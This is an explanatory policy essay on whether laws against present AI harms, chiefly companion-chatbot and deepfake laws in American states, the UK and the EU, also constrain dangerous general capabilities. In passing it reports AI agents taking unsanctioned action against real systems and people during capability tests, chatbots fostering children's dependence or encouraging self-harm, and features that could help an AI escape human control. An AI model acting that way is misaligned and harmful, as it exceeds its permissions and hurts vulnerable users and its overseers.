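# Whether laws against specific present AI harms also constrain dangerous general capabilities

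## The laws, the capabilities and the claim that connects them

Legislatures have passed many laws against particular harms from artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, fabricated sexual images of real people, and programs that manipulate their users. Researchers and some governments also worry that the most capable AI systems could one day contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The claim connecting these two concerns is that a law against a present harm might also limit the abilities that make AI dangerous.

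A *narrow harm law* targets one present harm from AI rather than AI capabilities in general. A *frontier law* targets catastrophic risks from the most capable models. A *spillover* is an unintended effect of a narrow harm law on dangerous capabilities or on society's power to govern them.

Most AI legislation is not aimed at preventing catastrophe. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from fake images to biased hiring software. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, names three states with frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois. If spillovers are real and large, laws passed for other reasons also provide a good deal of protection against catastrophe. If not, people who back narrow laws for that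 reason are counting on protection they do not have. Advocates also dispute whether narrow laws lead to broader ones or take their place.

### How a model is made, and where a law can take hold

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the developer of a language model has it predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous amount of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that the developer gives the model no particular task at this stage other than prediction. In learning to predict, the model builds an internal representation of the text that it can use for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, from drafting legal documents to fixing software.

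The next stage is *post-training*, in which the developer trains the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and does certain jobs better. Wang and colleagues point out that most of these steps modify a working model without changing its general-purpose character. A different company can carry them out without knowing how the original developer built the model.

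The *product layer* is everything around the model that a company can change without retraining it, such as filters, age checks, notices, time limits and account rules. Different products often use the same model, which may run a companion app, a coding assistant and a bank's help desk. Some developers publish a model's parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. Users of such an *open-weight model* can do without the developer's product layer.

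Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven kinds of actor along the chain, from chip designers to end users. The law can place a duty on any of them.

| Stage | Who acts there | A duty that could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Chip makers, data-center operators | Limits on making, selling or renting hardware |
| Data | Companies that collect or license text and images | Privacy and copyright rules on what they may gather |
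| Pretraining | The model's developer | Safety duties that begin at a set amount of computing power |
| Post-training | The developer, or a company adapting the model | A duty to make the model refuse certain requests |
| Product layer | Whoever sells the product | Age checks, notices, filters, time limits |
| Distribution and use | Online platforms, individual users | Removal of illegal images, penalties for the people who make them |

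In Curl and Rozenshtein's analysis, rules get blunter the further upstream they apply. A limit on chips affects both cancer research and malware, while a duty on companion apps affects only those apps. Bluntness is a defect for someone drafting a narrow harm law, but it appeals to anyone hoping such a law will also constrain dangerous general capabilities, because those capabilities arise upstream. As Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, training establishes these capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, although no single application reveals them all.

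Narrow harms do not always belong downstream. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A law against that harm can therefore affect how a developer makes the model.

### Capability, propensity and catastrophe

A *general capability* is an ability that a model can apply across many tasks, such as reasoning, programming, planning, or acting as an agent (carrying out a job over many steps with tools like a web browser). A *dangerous capability* is one that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. The two overlap, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject. A model that can read unfamiliar code, spot a flaw and write a repair has much of what it needs to write an attack on the same flaw, so developers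 can create a dangerous capability without intending to.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, its propensity to write them falls, but its skill at writing persuasive emails does not change. Both properties matter for safety. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues recount, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. Those agents were able to take these actions and also tended to take them without permission.

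*Catastrophic risk* has a definition in statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which a public archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

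- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophic risk if companion chatbots drove ten thousand teenagers to self-harm, one at a time, over several years, because its definition requires a "single incident". This exclusion reflects the different starting points of SB 53 and laws against specific present harms, and is not a flaw in the statute.

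### A frontier law beside a narrow one

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The act does not limit a model's capabilities, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a capability counts as dangerous.

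New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident (the news site Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state opened registration on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). It is uncertain how long the state laws will last, because a draft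 federal bill would override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The contents page of the New York State Senate's *General Business Law* lists both kinds of law. Article 44-B is the RAISE Act, and Article 47 covers AI companion models. They differ in their *trigger*, the fact that makes a law apply to a product, model or company. The RAISE Act's trigger is computing power, and revenue determines who has the heavier duties. A companion law's trigger is typically a product feature, such as simulating a relationship with the user. A company can redesign a product so that a companion law no longer applies, but this would not exempt a model from the RAISE Act, because the computing power has already been used to make it.

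Schwab and colleagues had to draw this sort of line systematically when they searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil and South Korea, for rules on general-purpose AI. A rule qualified automatically if it addressed loss of control or *uplift* toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, meaning a significant boost to someone's capacity to develop or use them. They reasoned that both risks come with advanced general abilities and not with narrow systems. Rules on more ordinary harms, such as voice cloning, faced a stricter test. If a technology-neutral text didn't define general-purpose AI, such a rule counted only if the text named the harm as its target and expressly extended its duties to AI-made material.

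They then sorted 127 prohibitions by what each forbids. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. An evaluator can test for a capability before release, but a ban on a use can be enforced only after someone breaks it.

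The survey shows that legislatures, at least in these twenty places, rarely forbid an ability outright. It leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It also covers only what legal texts require, not how companies respond, so it cannot be used to determine whether a ban on a use ever changed a model.

Wang and colleagues think legislators are right to concentrate on uses. A general-purpose model's applications have little in common beyond technical properties such as size and computing power, which are poor proxies for harm. Rules on the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." If that is correct, a well-drafted law against a specific harm is designed to leave general capability unconstrained, and a large effect on general capability would suggest that the law was poorly targeted.

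### What "constrain" can mean

People who say that a narrow law constrains dangerous AI can mean three different things. They may mean that the law limits what models can do, because a developer trains a weaker model, delays training, or leaves out some ability. They may mean that it limits who can use a model and how, so that the ability exists but children, anonymous users or the residents of some state cannot reach it, or can reach it only through filters. Or they may mean that it strengthens later control by leaving behind an agency with technical staff, a court precedent, a habit of reporting incidents, or voters who expect AI companies to be accountable.

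A law can easily have one of these effects without the others. An age check limits access but does not change the copy of the model that the developer's own staff use. A testing office that has never blocked a product may still matter a great deal in five years. California's frontier law, SB 53, does not cap ability and works mainly through later control, using published frameworks and incident reports, so it would be unfair to dismiss a narrow law merely because it sets no cap.

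A workable test for limits on ability and on access is to identify the *cheapest compliance route*, the least costly lawful way for a company to satisfy the rule, and see what it changes. If that route leaves general capability unchanged, the rule does not constrain that capability, however strict its wording.

Suppose a state forbids AI programs to place bets for their users. A company there sells an assistant that can plan a task and operate websites. The company could retrain the model so that it can no longer operate websites, but it would lose most of its customers. Instead, it has an engineer spend an afternoon writing a list of gambling sites that the assistant will not open for anyone in that state. This slightly reduces access to one service, and the model plans and browses as well as it did before. Suppose instead that the law forbids anyone to offer a program that operates websites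 unless a person approves each step. Blocking a list of sites would not satisfy this law, so the company would have to slow the product down for every user in the state or leave. If enough large states passed the same law, the company would have less reason to train models to operate websites.

The test can mislead because it assumes that a company knows what the rule requires. A company facing vague wording and heavy damages may cut far more than it has to. A cheap filter also becomes expensive if it leaks and every leak brings a fine. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on whether a company can limit the changes it makes for European law to the European market. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so strict rules in one market need not affect the others. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's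 code of practice for general-purpose AI work on the model itself, and that customizing a model for each market costs enough to make the code a global baseline for the companies that signed it. Both arguments depend on whether compliance requires changing the model.

### Where the hope came from

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is an early and unusually frank statement of the hope. Katja Grace wrote it for the research group AI Impacts, arguing against people who feared catastrophe from AI but dismissed any attempt to slow it. She used "slowing down" to include a general loss of speed, as when funding falls; a shift of effort away from the riskier kinds of work; and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

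Grace considered the objection that regulators understand too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. Grace replied that slowing a broad area of activity does not require discernment, and that "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day," usually unintentionally. It takes much less understanding to mess up a car than to make it run well. As an example, Grace said that research-ethics and data-protection rules had accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of a recent survey project, though the research was innocuous.

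Grace offered this as a guess, and could "go either way" on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea. Grace also thought that people who worry about AI too readily treat a small effect as no effect, and so see a regulation as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. That is a fair warning against relying too heavily on the cheapest-compliance test. Even if complying with one law takes only an afternoon, as with a list of gambling sites, complying with hundreds of such laws would take hundreds of afternoons. But Grace's argument was about slowing a broad area. A rule on companion chatbots obstructs only one part of the industry, and the engineers and money it displaces may move to coding agents, which could increase the risk of cyberattack.

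*Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* is a one-page document that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It selects three proposals that the center believes would address both kinds of harm. Legal liability would compensate people whom AI harms now and give companies a reason to put safety first. Closer scrutiny of development, especially of training data, would help against bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work, and would also slow capabilities research. Human oversight of automated systems would let a person override an unfair decision today and disable a hazardous system later. The center also hoped to build consensus between researchers who work on fairness and accountability and those who work on safety.

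The document asserts these benefits but does not measure them. None of its proposals is a narrow harm law. Liability can apply to many kinds of harm, scrutiny of training data affects the developer before any product exists, and the oversight rule covers a whole class of high-risk systems. A law that forbids chatbots to flirt with twelve-year-olds has none of that breadth as written. If it restrains anything more general, it does so through the specific changes companies make to obey it.

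## Companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as they would to a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Millions of people use them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and the programs generally keep track of what users tell them. Several teenagers died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and their parents' lawsuits shaped the bills that followed. The resulting laws are a good first test for spillovers because companion apps often share a model with other products, so a law that changed the model would affect those products too.

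The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year, 53 percent of them from Democrats and 46 percent from Republicans. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion chatbot laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

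### What the laws require

All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to crisis services. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, providers must generally take reasonable measures to block sexual content, to avoid rewarding a child for staying longer, and to keep the chatbot from fostering dependence, which it might do by discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. Parents generally get tools to manage privacy settings and screen time.

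Tobey and colleagues note that in most of these states, the duties begin only once a provider knows or should know that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires only efforts proportionate to the risk of a child reaching sexually explicit features.

A company can do nearly all of this in the product layer. A notice is a line of text shown on a timer. A crisis protocol can consist of a prepared reply with a hotline number and a *classifier*, a small separate program that sorts messages by content. To limit sexual or manipulative talk, a developer can post-train the model itself to avoid it, but the company can also write an instruction that the model receives only when the account belongs to a child.

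California has gone further than most states. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, dates from October 13, 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). The law required platforms to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a chatbot (AP, *California governor signs law to protect kids*) and to maintain a protocol against self-harm content. It also required platforms to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

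SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces the parts of SB 243 that dealt with known minors. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lawmakers had paired SB 1119 with AB 2023, which the Assembly passed by 66 votes to 8. AB 2023 did not reach the governor because the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

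The main duties in SB 1119, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, begin on July 1, 2027. A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must start their accounts with settings that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
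- Total use of the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

The company must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot conduct toward children. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping the child hide their chatbot use from parents. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess its risks to children, and large companies will later need independent audits.

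Under the enacted text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that is safe, or connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. These requirements are looser than press accounts suggest. Lecher, for example, wrote that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

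These requirements are quickly getting stricter. When the Future of Privacy Forum surveyed the bills early in 2026, none set session limits or required a chatbot to end a risky conversation. By September, California had enacted a one-hour limit. The Miami Herald reported that Colorado's Senate had also voted to require chatbots to end any conversation that turned sexual. But a session limit restricts an account's use of the chatbot without making the underlying model any less capable.

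A company can also avoid most of SB 1119 by excluding children. It still has to determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it doesn't need the risk assessment, the default settings or the audit. Alternatively, a company can skip age checks and give everyone the protections meant for children, but one with paying adult customers is unlikely to limit them to two hours a day just to avoid checking their ages.

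### What makes a product a companion

The duties apply only to products that meet a law's definition, and the definitions vary considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum separates those based on what a chatbot can do, how it behaves and what its maker intends. Four states use broader wording, covering any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it forms a relationship with anyone.

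| Trigger | Where it appears | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is capable of simulating a social relationship | California | Limit the product until it cannot sustain a relationship |
| The system behaves like a companion, for example by retaining personal information between sessions or starting emotional conversations | New York | Switch those behaviors off |
| The maker designs or markets the system as a companion | The proposed federal GUARD Act | Design and sell it as a general assistant |
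| The system simulates human conversation | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Qualify for an exemption |

The trigger in California's law already refers to a capability, and a general assistant that remembers its users could well meet it. The law still does not limit capability, because a company can provide the required notices, time limits and crisis protocol while making its models as capable as it likes.

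Exemptions narrow the laws further. Every state but Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, according to Tobey and colleagues. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the limits of these exemptions are unclear, because a customer-service bot may also answer general questions and move into open-ended conversation. For dangerous capabilities, these unclear cases matter less than the products that are clearly exempt. Coding agents and research tools, where skill at finding software flaws is most likely to develop, are mostly business products.

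The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has seven exemptions. Six cover business chatbots, some video-game characters, smart speakers, classroom tools, health-care aids and single-task programs. The seventh protects anyone who supplies a model to another company without solely determining how that model reaches its users. If a developer rents its model to a companion app, the app's owner has the duties and the developer has none. A developer with its own consumer chatbot is still the operator of that product. But when a model reaches the public through other companies, the law places no duty on its developer, the only actor that could change the model's general capabilities during pretraining.

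### Who shaped the wording

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in similar ways. Five of them, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots built into another service. This could exempt popular chatbots from Google and Meta, which can put them in a search engine or a messaging app instead of offering them separately. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone, and set a high standard for proving that a company knew a user was a child.

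Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on March 18. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about whether it had shaped the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had seen no model bill but described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers. This is good evidence that Google influenced the wording, but it does not establish that Google wrote the text the six bills share.

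The drafts are also an unreliable guide to the final laws. By September, all of the six states except Arizona had companion laws. Hawaii, where Google had asked for changes, enacted the only one of the twelve laws with no exceptions for business or narrow uses. In Colorado, parents' groups and the mother of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide, opposed the bill because they thought it too weak, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*.

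Consumer groups also give legislators model bills. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is assembled where possible from existing laws and bills, and is drafted to survive constitutional challenges from the industry.

Google supports some federal rules for chatbots. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards for minors, guidelines for how AI interacts with minors, and a protocol that pauses conversations about self-harm and directs the user to help. None of these would require a developer to train a less capable model.

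OpenAI backed SB 1119 on similar grounds, saying in a statement quoted by Lecher that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." An earlier California bill, AB 1064, had put that access at risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) recounts that Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025 because its prohibitions were so broad that they might have amounted to a ban on children using conversational chatbots. A developer racing to build stronger models would be unlikely to endorse a rule that it expected to slow it down, so OpenAI's endorsement is modest evidence that SB 1119 doesn't constrain general capabilities. The endorsement doesn't make the law worthless to children, since companies can support a law for good reasons.

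### What companies changed

Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion apps, made the most drastic change. In 2025, weeks after Peralta's family sued, it said it would bar users under 18, according to the Kiowa County Press. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers in September 2025, after a family alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" for their son. OpenAI's measures for teenagers also include parental controls and age prediction, which uses software to estimate whether someone is a minor from how they use their account.

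All of these changes are to the product layer. Character.AI changed who may hold an account. Parental controls change an account's settings, and age prediction uses a separate program to decide which settings apply. OpenAI can add both of these features and still sell the same underlying model to a software company.

The companion laws also seem unlikely to have caused these changes. The companies acted about a year before SB 1119 and before most of the other state laws. Both had just been in the news over lawsuits, and Semafor described such voluntary steps as a possible attempt to prevent federal regulation. The threat of damages and future laws probably had more influence than any statute then in force.

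The changes did affect access. If Character.AI's age check works, children cannot use its chatbots, which may protect them from a great deal of harm. The check does much less to prevent catastrophe. Teenagers have carried out serious computer intrusions, so keeping them away from capable models has some value, but a determined sixteen-year-old can lie about their age or use an open-weight model. The check also doesn't restrict adults, who are the people most likely to build a biological weapon.

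A child-safety rule could end up changing a product for all users. Connecticut requires hourly notices for minors and a notice every three hours for adults, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that the hourly notice could become the default if companies prefer to run a single system. Similarly, a company that has to stop its chatbot from flattering children might find it simplest to post-train the model not to flatter anyone. This would change how the model tends to behave with all users, perhaps for the better, but it would not reduce the model's capabilities.

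### Connecticut's "capable of" clause

For a few weeks in 2026, Connecticut considered a rule about what a chatbot can do. OLR (2026), the legislature's research office, analyzed an April version of the state's bill that prohibited companies from providing an AI companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" any of eight things. These included encouraging self-harm or illegal activity, engaging in romantic or sexual interaction, discouraging a child from seeking help, offering mental health services outside strict exceptions, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy.

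The definition of a companion was also broad, covering any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation. DLA Piper concluded that this appeared to include every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. The firm argued that the rule might effectively ban providing chatbots to anyone under 18 in the state, because developers find it hard to build reliable guardrails into language models.

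A company with a general assistant that helps with homework, writes code and chats about anything would have had roughly five options if it had many teenage users in Connecticut. They are ranked below from cheapest to most expensive, but the ranking is an estimate because companies rarely publish what such measures cost.

| Option | What changes | Main cost | Would it satisfy the April wording? |
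|---|---|---|---|
| Market the assistant as a research or productivity tool | Advertising | Very low | Doubtful, if it still chats about anything |
| Filter outputs on minors' accounts | Product layer | Low, if the company already runs filters | Doubtful, because filters leak |
| Exclude minors | Product layer | Lost young users, and some adults wrongly blocked | Yes, if the age check is reasonable |
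| Offer minors a restricted version | Product layer, perhaps post-training | A second product to design, test and maintain | Probably, if it is narrow enough |
| Retrain the general model | Post-training or pretraining | Very high, with effects on every customer | Doubtful |

The first option would have relied on an exemption for systems that a company primarily designs and markets for research, technical help or efficiency. A specialized coding tool would have qualified, but an assistant that also comforts users after a breakup probably would not have.

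The April wording made it risky for companies to rely on filtering, the obvious response to most content rules. A company with a duty to take reasonable measures can defend itself by showing that its filter was good. Under a ban on capability, however, a single transcript of the assistant encouraging a child to starve themselves is evidence that the product could do so, and the company would then find it hard to argue that the next such transcript was unforeseeable.

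The penalties made this worse. According to OLR, a court could have imposed up to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on minors, and families could have sued for punitive damages. If the company had 50,000 users under 18 in Connecticut and a court treated each one as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.25 billion. A court might well count violations differently, but the maximum penalty for even one is far more than a teenager's subscription is worth.

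Excluding minors would therefore have been the cheapest way to comply. The bill protected any company that had reasonably determined beforehand that a user was at least 18. The company would have had to buy or build an age check, lose its teenage users in one small state, and handle complaints from adults who were wrongly rejected. A restricted version, such as a tutor that discusses only schoolwork, would have kept some of those teenagers but required the company to run a second product.

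Retraining would have been the worst choice, because the company would have spent the most money and risked a worse product for every customer without being sure of complying. Encouraging someone to drink takes knowledge of alcohol, a sense of what the listener wants and an ability to write persuasively, all of which the model also needs for legitimate work. Post-training can make the model much less likely to use these abilities in this way, but it changes the model's propensity rather than removing the abilities, so a clever prompt may still bring the behavior out.

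So even a trigger worded in terms of capability would not have constrained general capabilities. The clause covered only what a product could do when a child used it, so a company could comply by barring children. To make companies change the model itself, the clause would have had to cover adults and business users as well. No general assistant could then have operated lawfully in Connecticut, and a company would leave one small state rather than rebuild its model. Retraining would have been worth considering only if several large states had copied the clause.

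A Senate amendment removed the "capable of" test from the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and the amended text became law on May 27, 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*). Later accounts, including the comparison by Tobey and colleagues, still present the test as Connecticut law. Under the enacted text, a company may provide a companion to a minor if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of harmful conduct. The definition of a companion now covers only systems able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and only the attorney general can enforce the rules.

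The new wording changes the cheapest way to comply. A company no longer has to exclude minors, because a filter as good as its competitors' should be enough. The companies also have a lot of influence over the industry standard. If they all improve their filters, the legal minimum rises, but no single company gains much by raising it.

California followed a similar course. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which contained broad prohibitions, and a year later SB 1119 required "reasonable measures" instead. In both states, wording strict enough to cut children off from general assistants was replaced by wording that lets companies keep serving children with better controls. These are only two cases, and the public texts do not explain why Connecticut's legislators changed their minds. Still, a legislature unwilling to deprive teenagers of general-purpose AI is unlikely to use a child-safety law to deprive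 everyone of it.

### Memory and unprompted contact

SB 1119's limits on memory and notifications are a harder case because they restrict features that make AI agents both useful and potentially dangerous. An agent working on a week-long project has to remember what it has already tried, and it may need to start work or contact someone without waiting for a prompt. Both abilities would also help an AI system trying to escape human control. In a companion chatbot, the same features help create attachment, because the program remembers a child's secrets and sends a message when the child has been away.

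Some of the laws' definitions also give companies a reason to leave memory out of consumer chatbots, because doing so can reduce their legal exposure. New York's definition includes retaining information about a user between sessions and starting emotional conversations. Connecticut's depends on whether a system can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which is difficult without memory. If enough states adopted such rules and companies preferred to build one product for everyone, work on memory might become less profitable.

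The incentive this argument identifies is real but probably weak. In many products, memory is software separate from the model that saves notes or earlier messages and adds them to the text the model reads in the next session. Switching it off for a child's account does not reduce the model's ability to use notes. Push notifications are even less connected to the model, and blocking them on a child's phone does not affect whether an agent in a data center can begin a task by itself.

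SB 1119 also limits memory only narrowly. Its definition of persistent memory excludes information that a chatbot needs to identify a user, apply the user's preferences or keep a child safe. A parent can switch memory back on. The act does not apply to chatbots that an employer provides exclusively to its staff, so it places no limit on how much memory those agents can have. Businesses pay the most for long-running agents, and the act gives developers no reason to sell businesses weaker ones.

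The argument would be much stronger if a companion law had led a developer to withhold memory from adults or postpone work on it. The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI instead involved age limits and controls on minors' accounts.

The leeway for older teenagers is a more plausible source of spillover. A company may give 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default if it has controls that stop memory from weakening its child-safety measures. The act mentions limits on long conversations as one such control. To use this option, a company has to learn how a model's behavior changes as remembered material accumulates, and how to keep it steady. The same knowledge would help keep an agent within its instructions during a week-long task. It would make the agent less likely to misbehave but leave its capabilities unchanged. This benefit depends on companies doing the research, even though leaving memory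 off for teenagers is cheaper.

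## Deepfake laws

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of a real person doing or saying something they never did. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly every American state prohibits sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. More than half also ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked such laws in Hawaii and California because they could deter parody and satire.

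Laws on companion chatbots mostly bind whoever runs the chatbot, while laws on sexual deepfakes vary more in whom they bind. Depending on the law, the duty falls on the person who makes or shares an image, the platform that hosts it, the maker of a tool designed to produce such images, or the developer of a general image model.

### People and platforms

In the United Kingdom, creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime since February 6, 2026, and so has asking someone else to create one. The request is an offense even if nobody makes the image, according to the law firm Richard Nelson LLP. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

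People comply with these laws by not making or publishing the images, and developers have no duty under them. One advantage of these laws over rules for companies is that they apply to someone running an open-weight model at home, where no company can filter its output.

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In September the agency was still explaining to victims how to report platforms that don't comply (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

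The cheapest way to comply is to set up a web form, pay people to read the requests, and run software that computes a short fingerprint of each removed file and deletes any other file that matches. A platform that also owns an image generator can do this without changing the generator, which could make a thousand more pictures in the day the platform takes to delete a reported one. A generator that shows its images only to the person who requested them may not have to comply at all, because the main definition of a covered platform, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, concerns services that primarily give users a forum for their own content.

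### Tools built for the purpose

A *nudify* app takes a photo of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, makes it an offense to make, adapt or supply a program or service for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made, adapted or supplied it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consented to the offense can be convicted along with the company. A defendant who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of such images without consent has a defense.

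The banned use is a nudify app's whole product, so its owner has no easy way to comply and stay in business. The owner has to close the app or run it from somewhere the police cannot reach. Moving abroad does not exempt British citizens and companies, because the offense also covers what they do overseas.

These laws don't require changes to a general model. Many nudify apps run on open-weight image models that someone else trained and published, so the model is still available to other apps after one is closed. A company that offers a general image editor faces legal risk only if a reasonable person would think it supplied the editor for making fake intimate images. Even then, good filters would support its defense.

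A second British offense distinguishes more explicitly between a general model and its adapted copies. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in July 2026, covers anything "made or adapted" to create sexual abuse images of children. It also punishes possession, with up to five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet on the act, the offense targets AI models optimized for this purpose. Someone who trains a general model further on abuse images would commit the offense, but the original developer ordinarily would not.

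### Developers of general image models

The European Union and Minnesota have also made the providers of general image tools responsible for sexual deepfakes. The EU's ban, an amendment to its AI Act, has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The enacted text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It prohibits putting an AI system on the market if the system is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. It also prohibits a system not intended for this if two conditions hold:

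- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct misuse.

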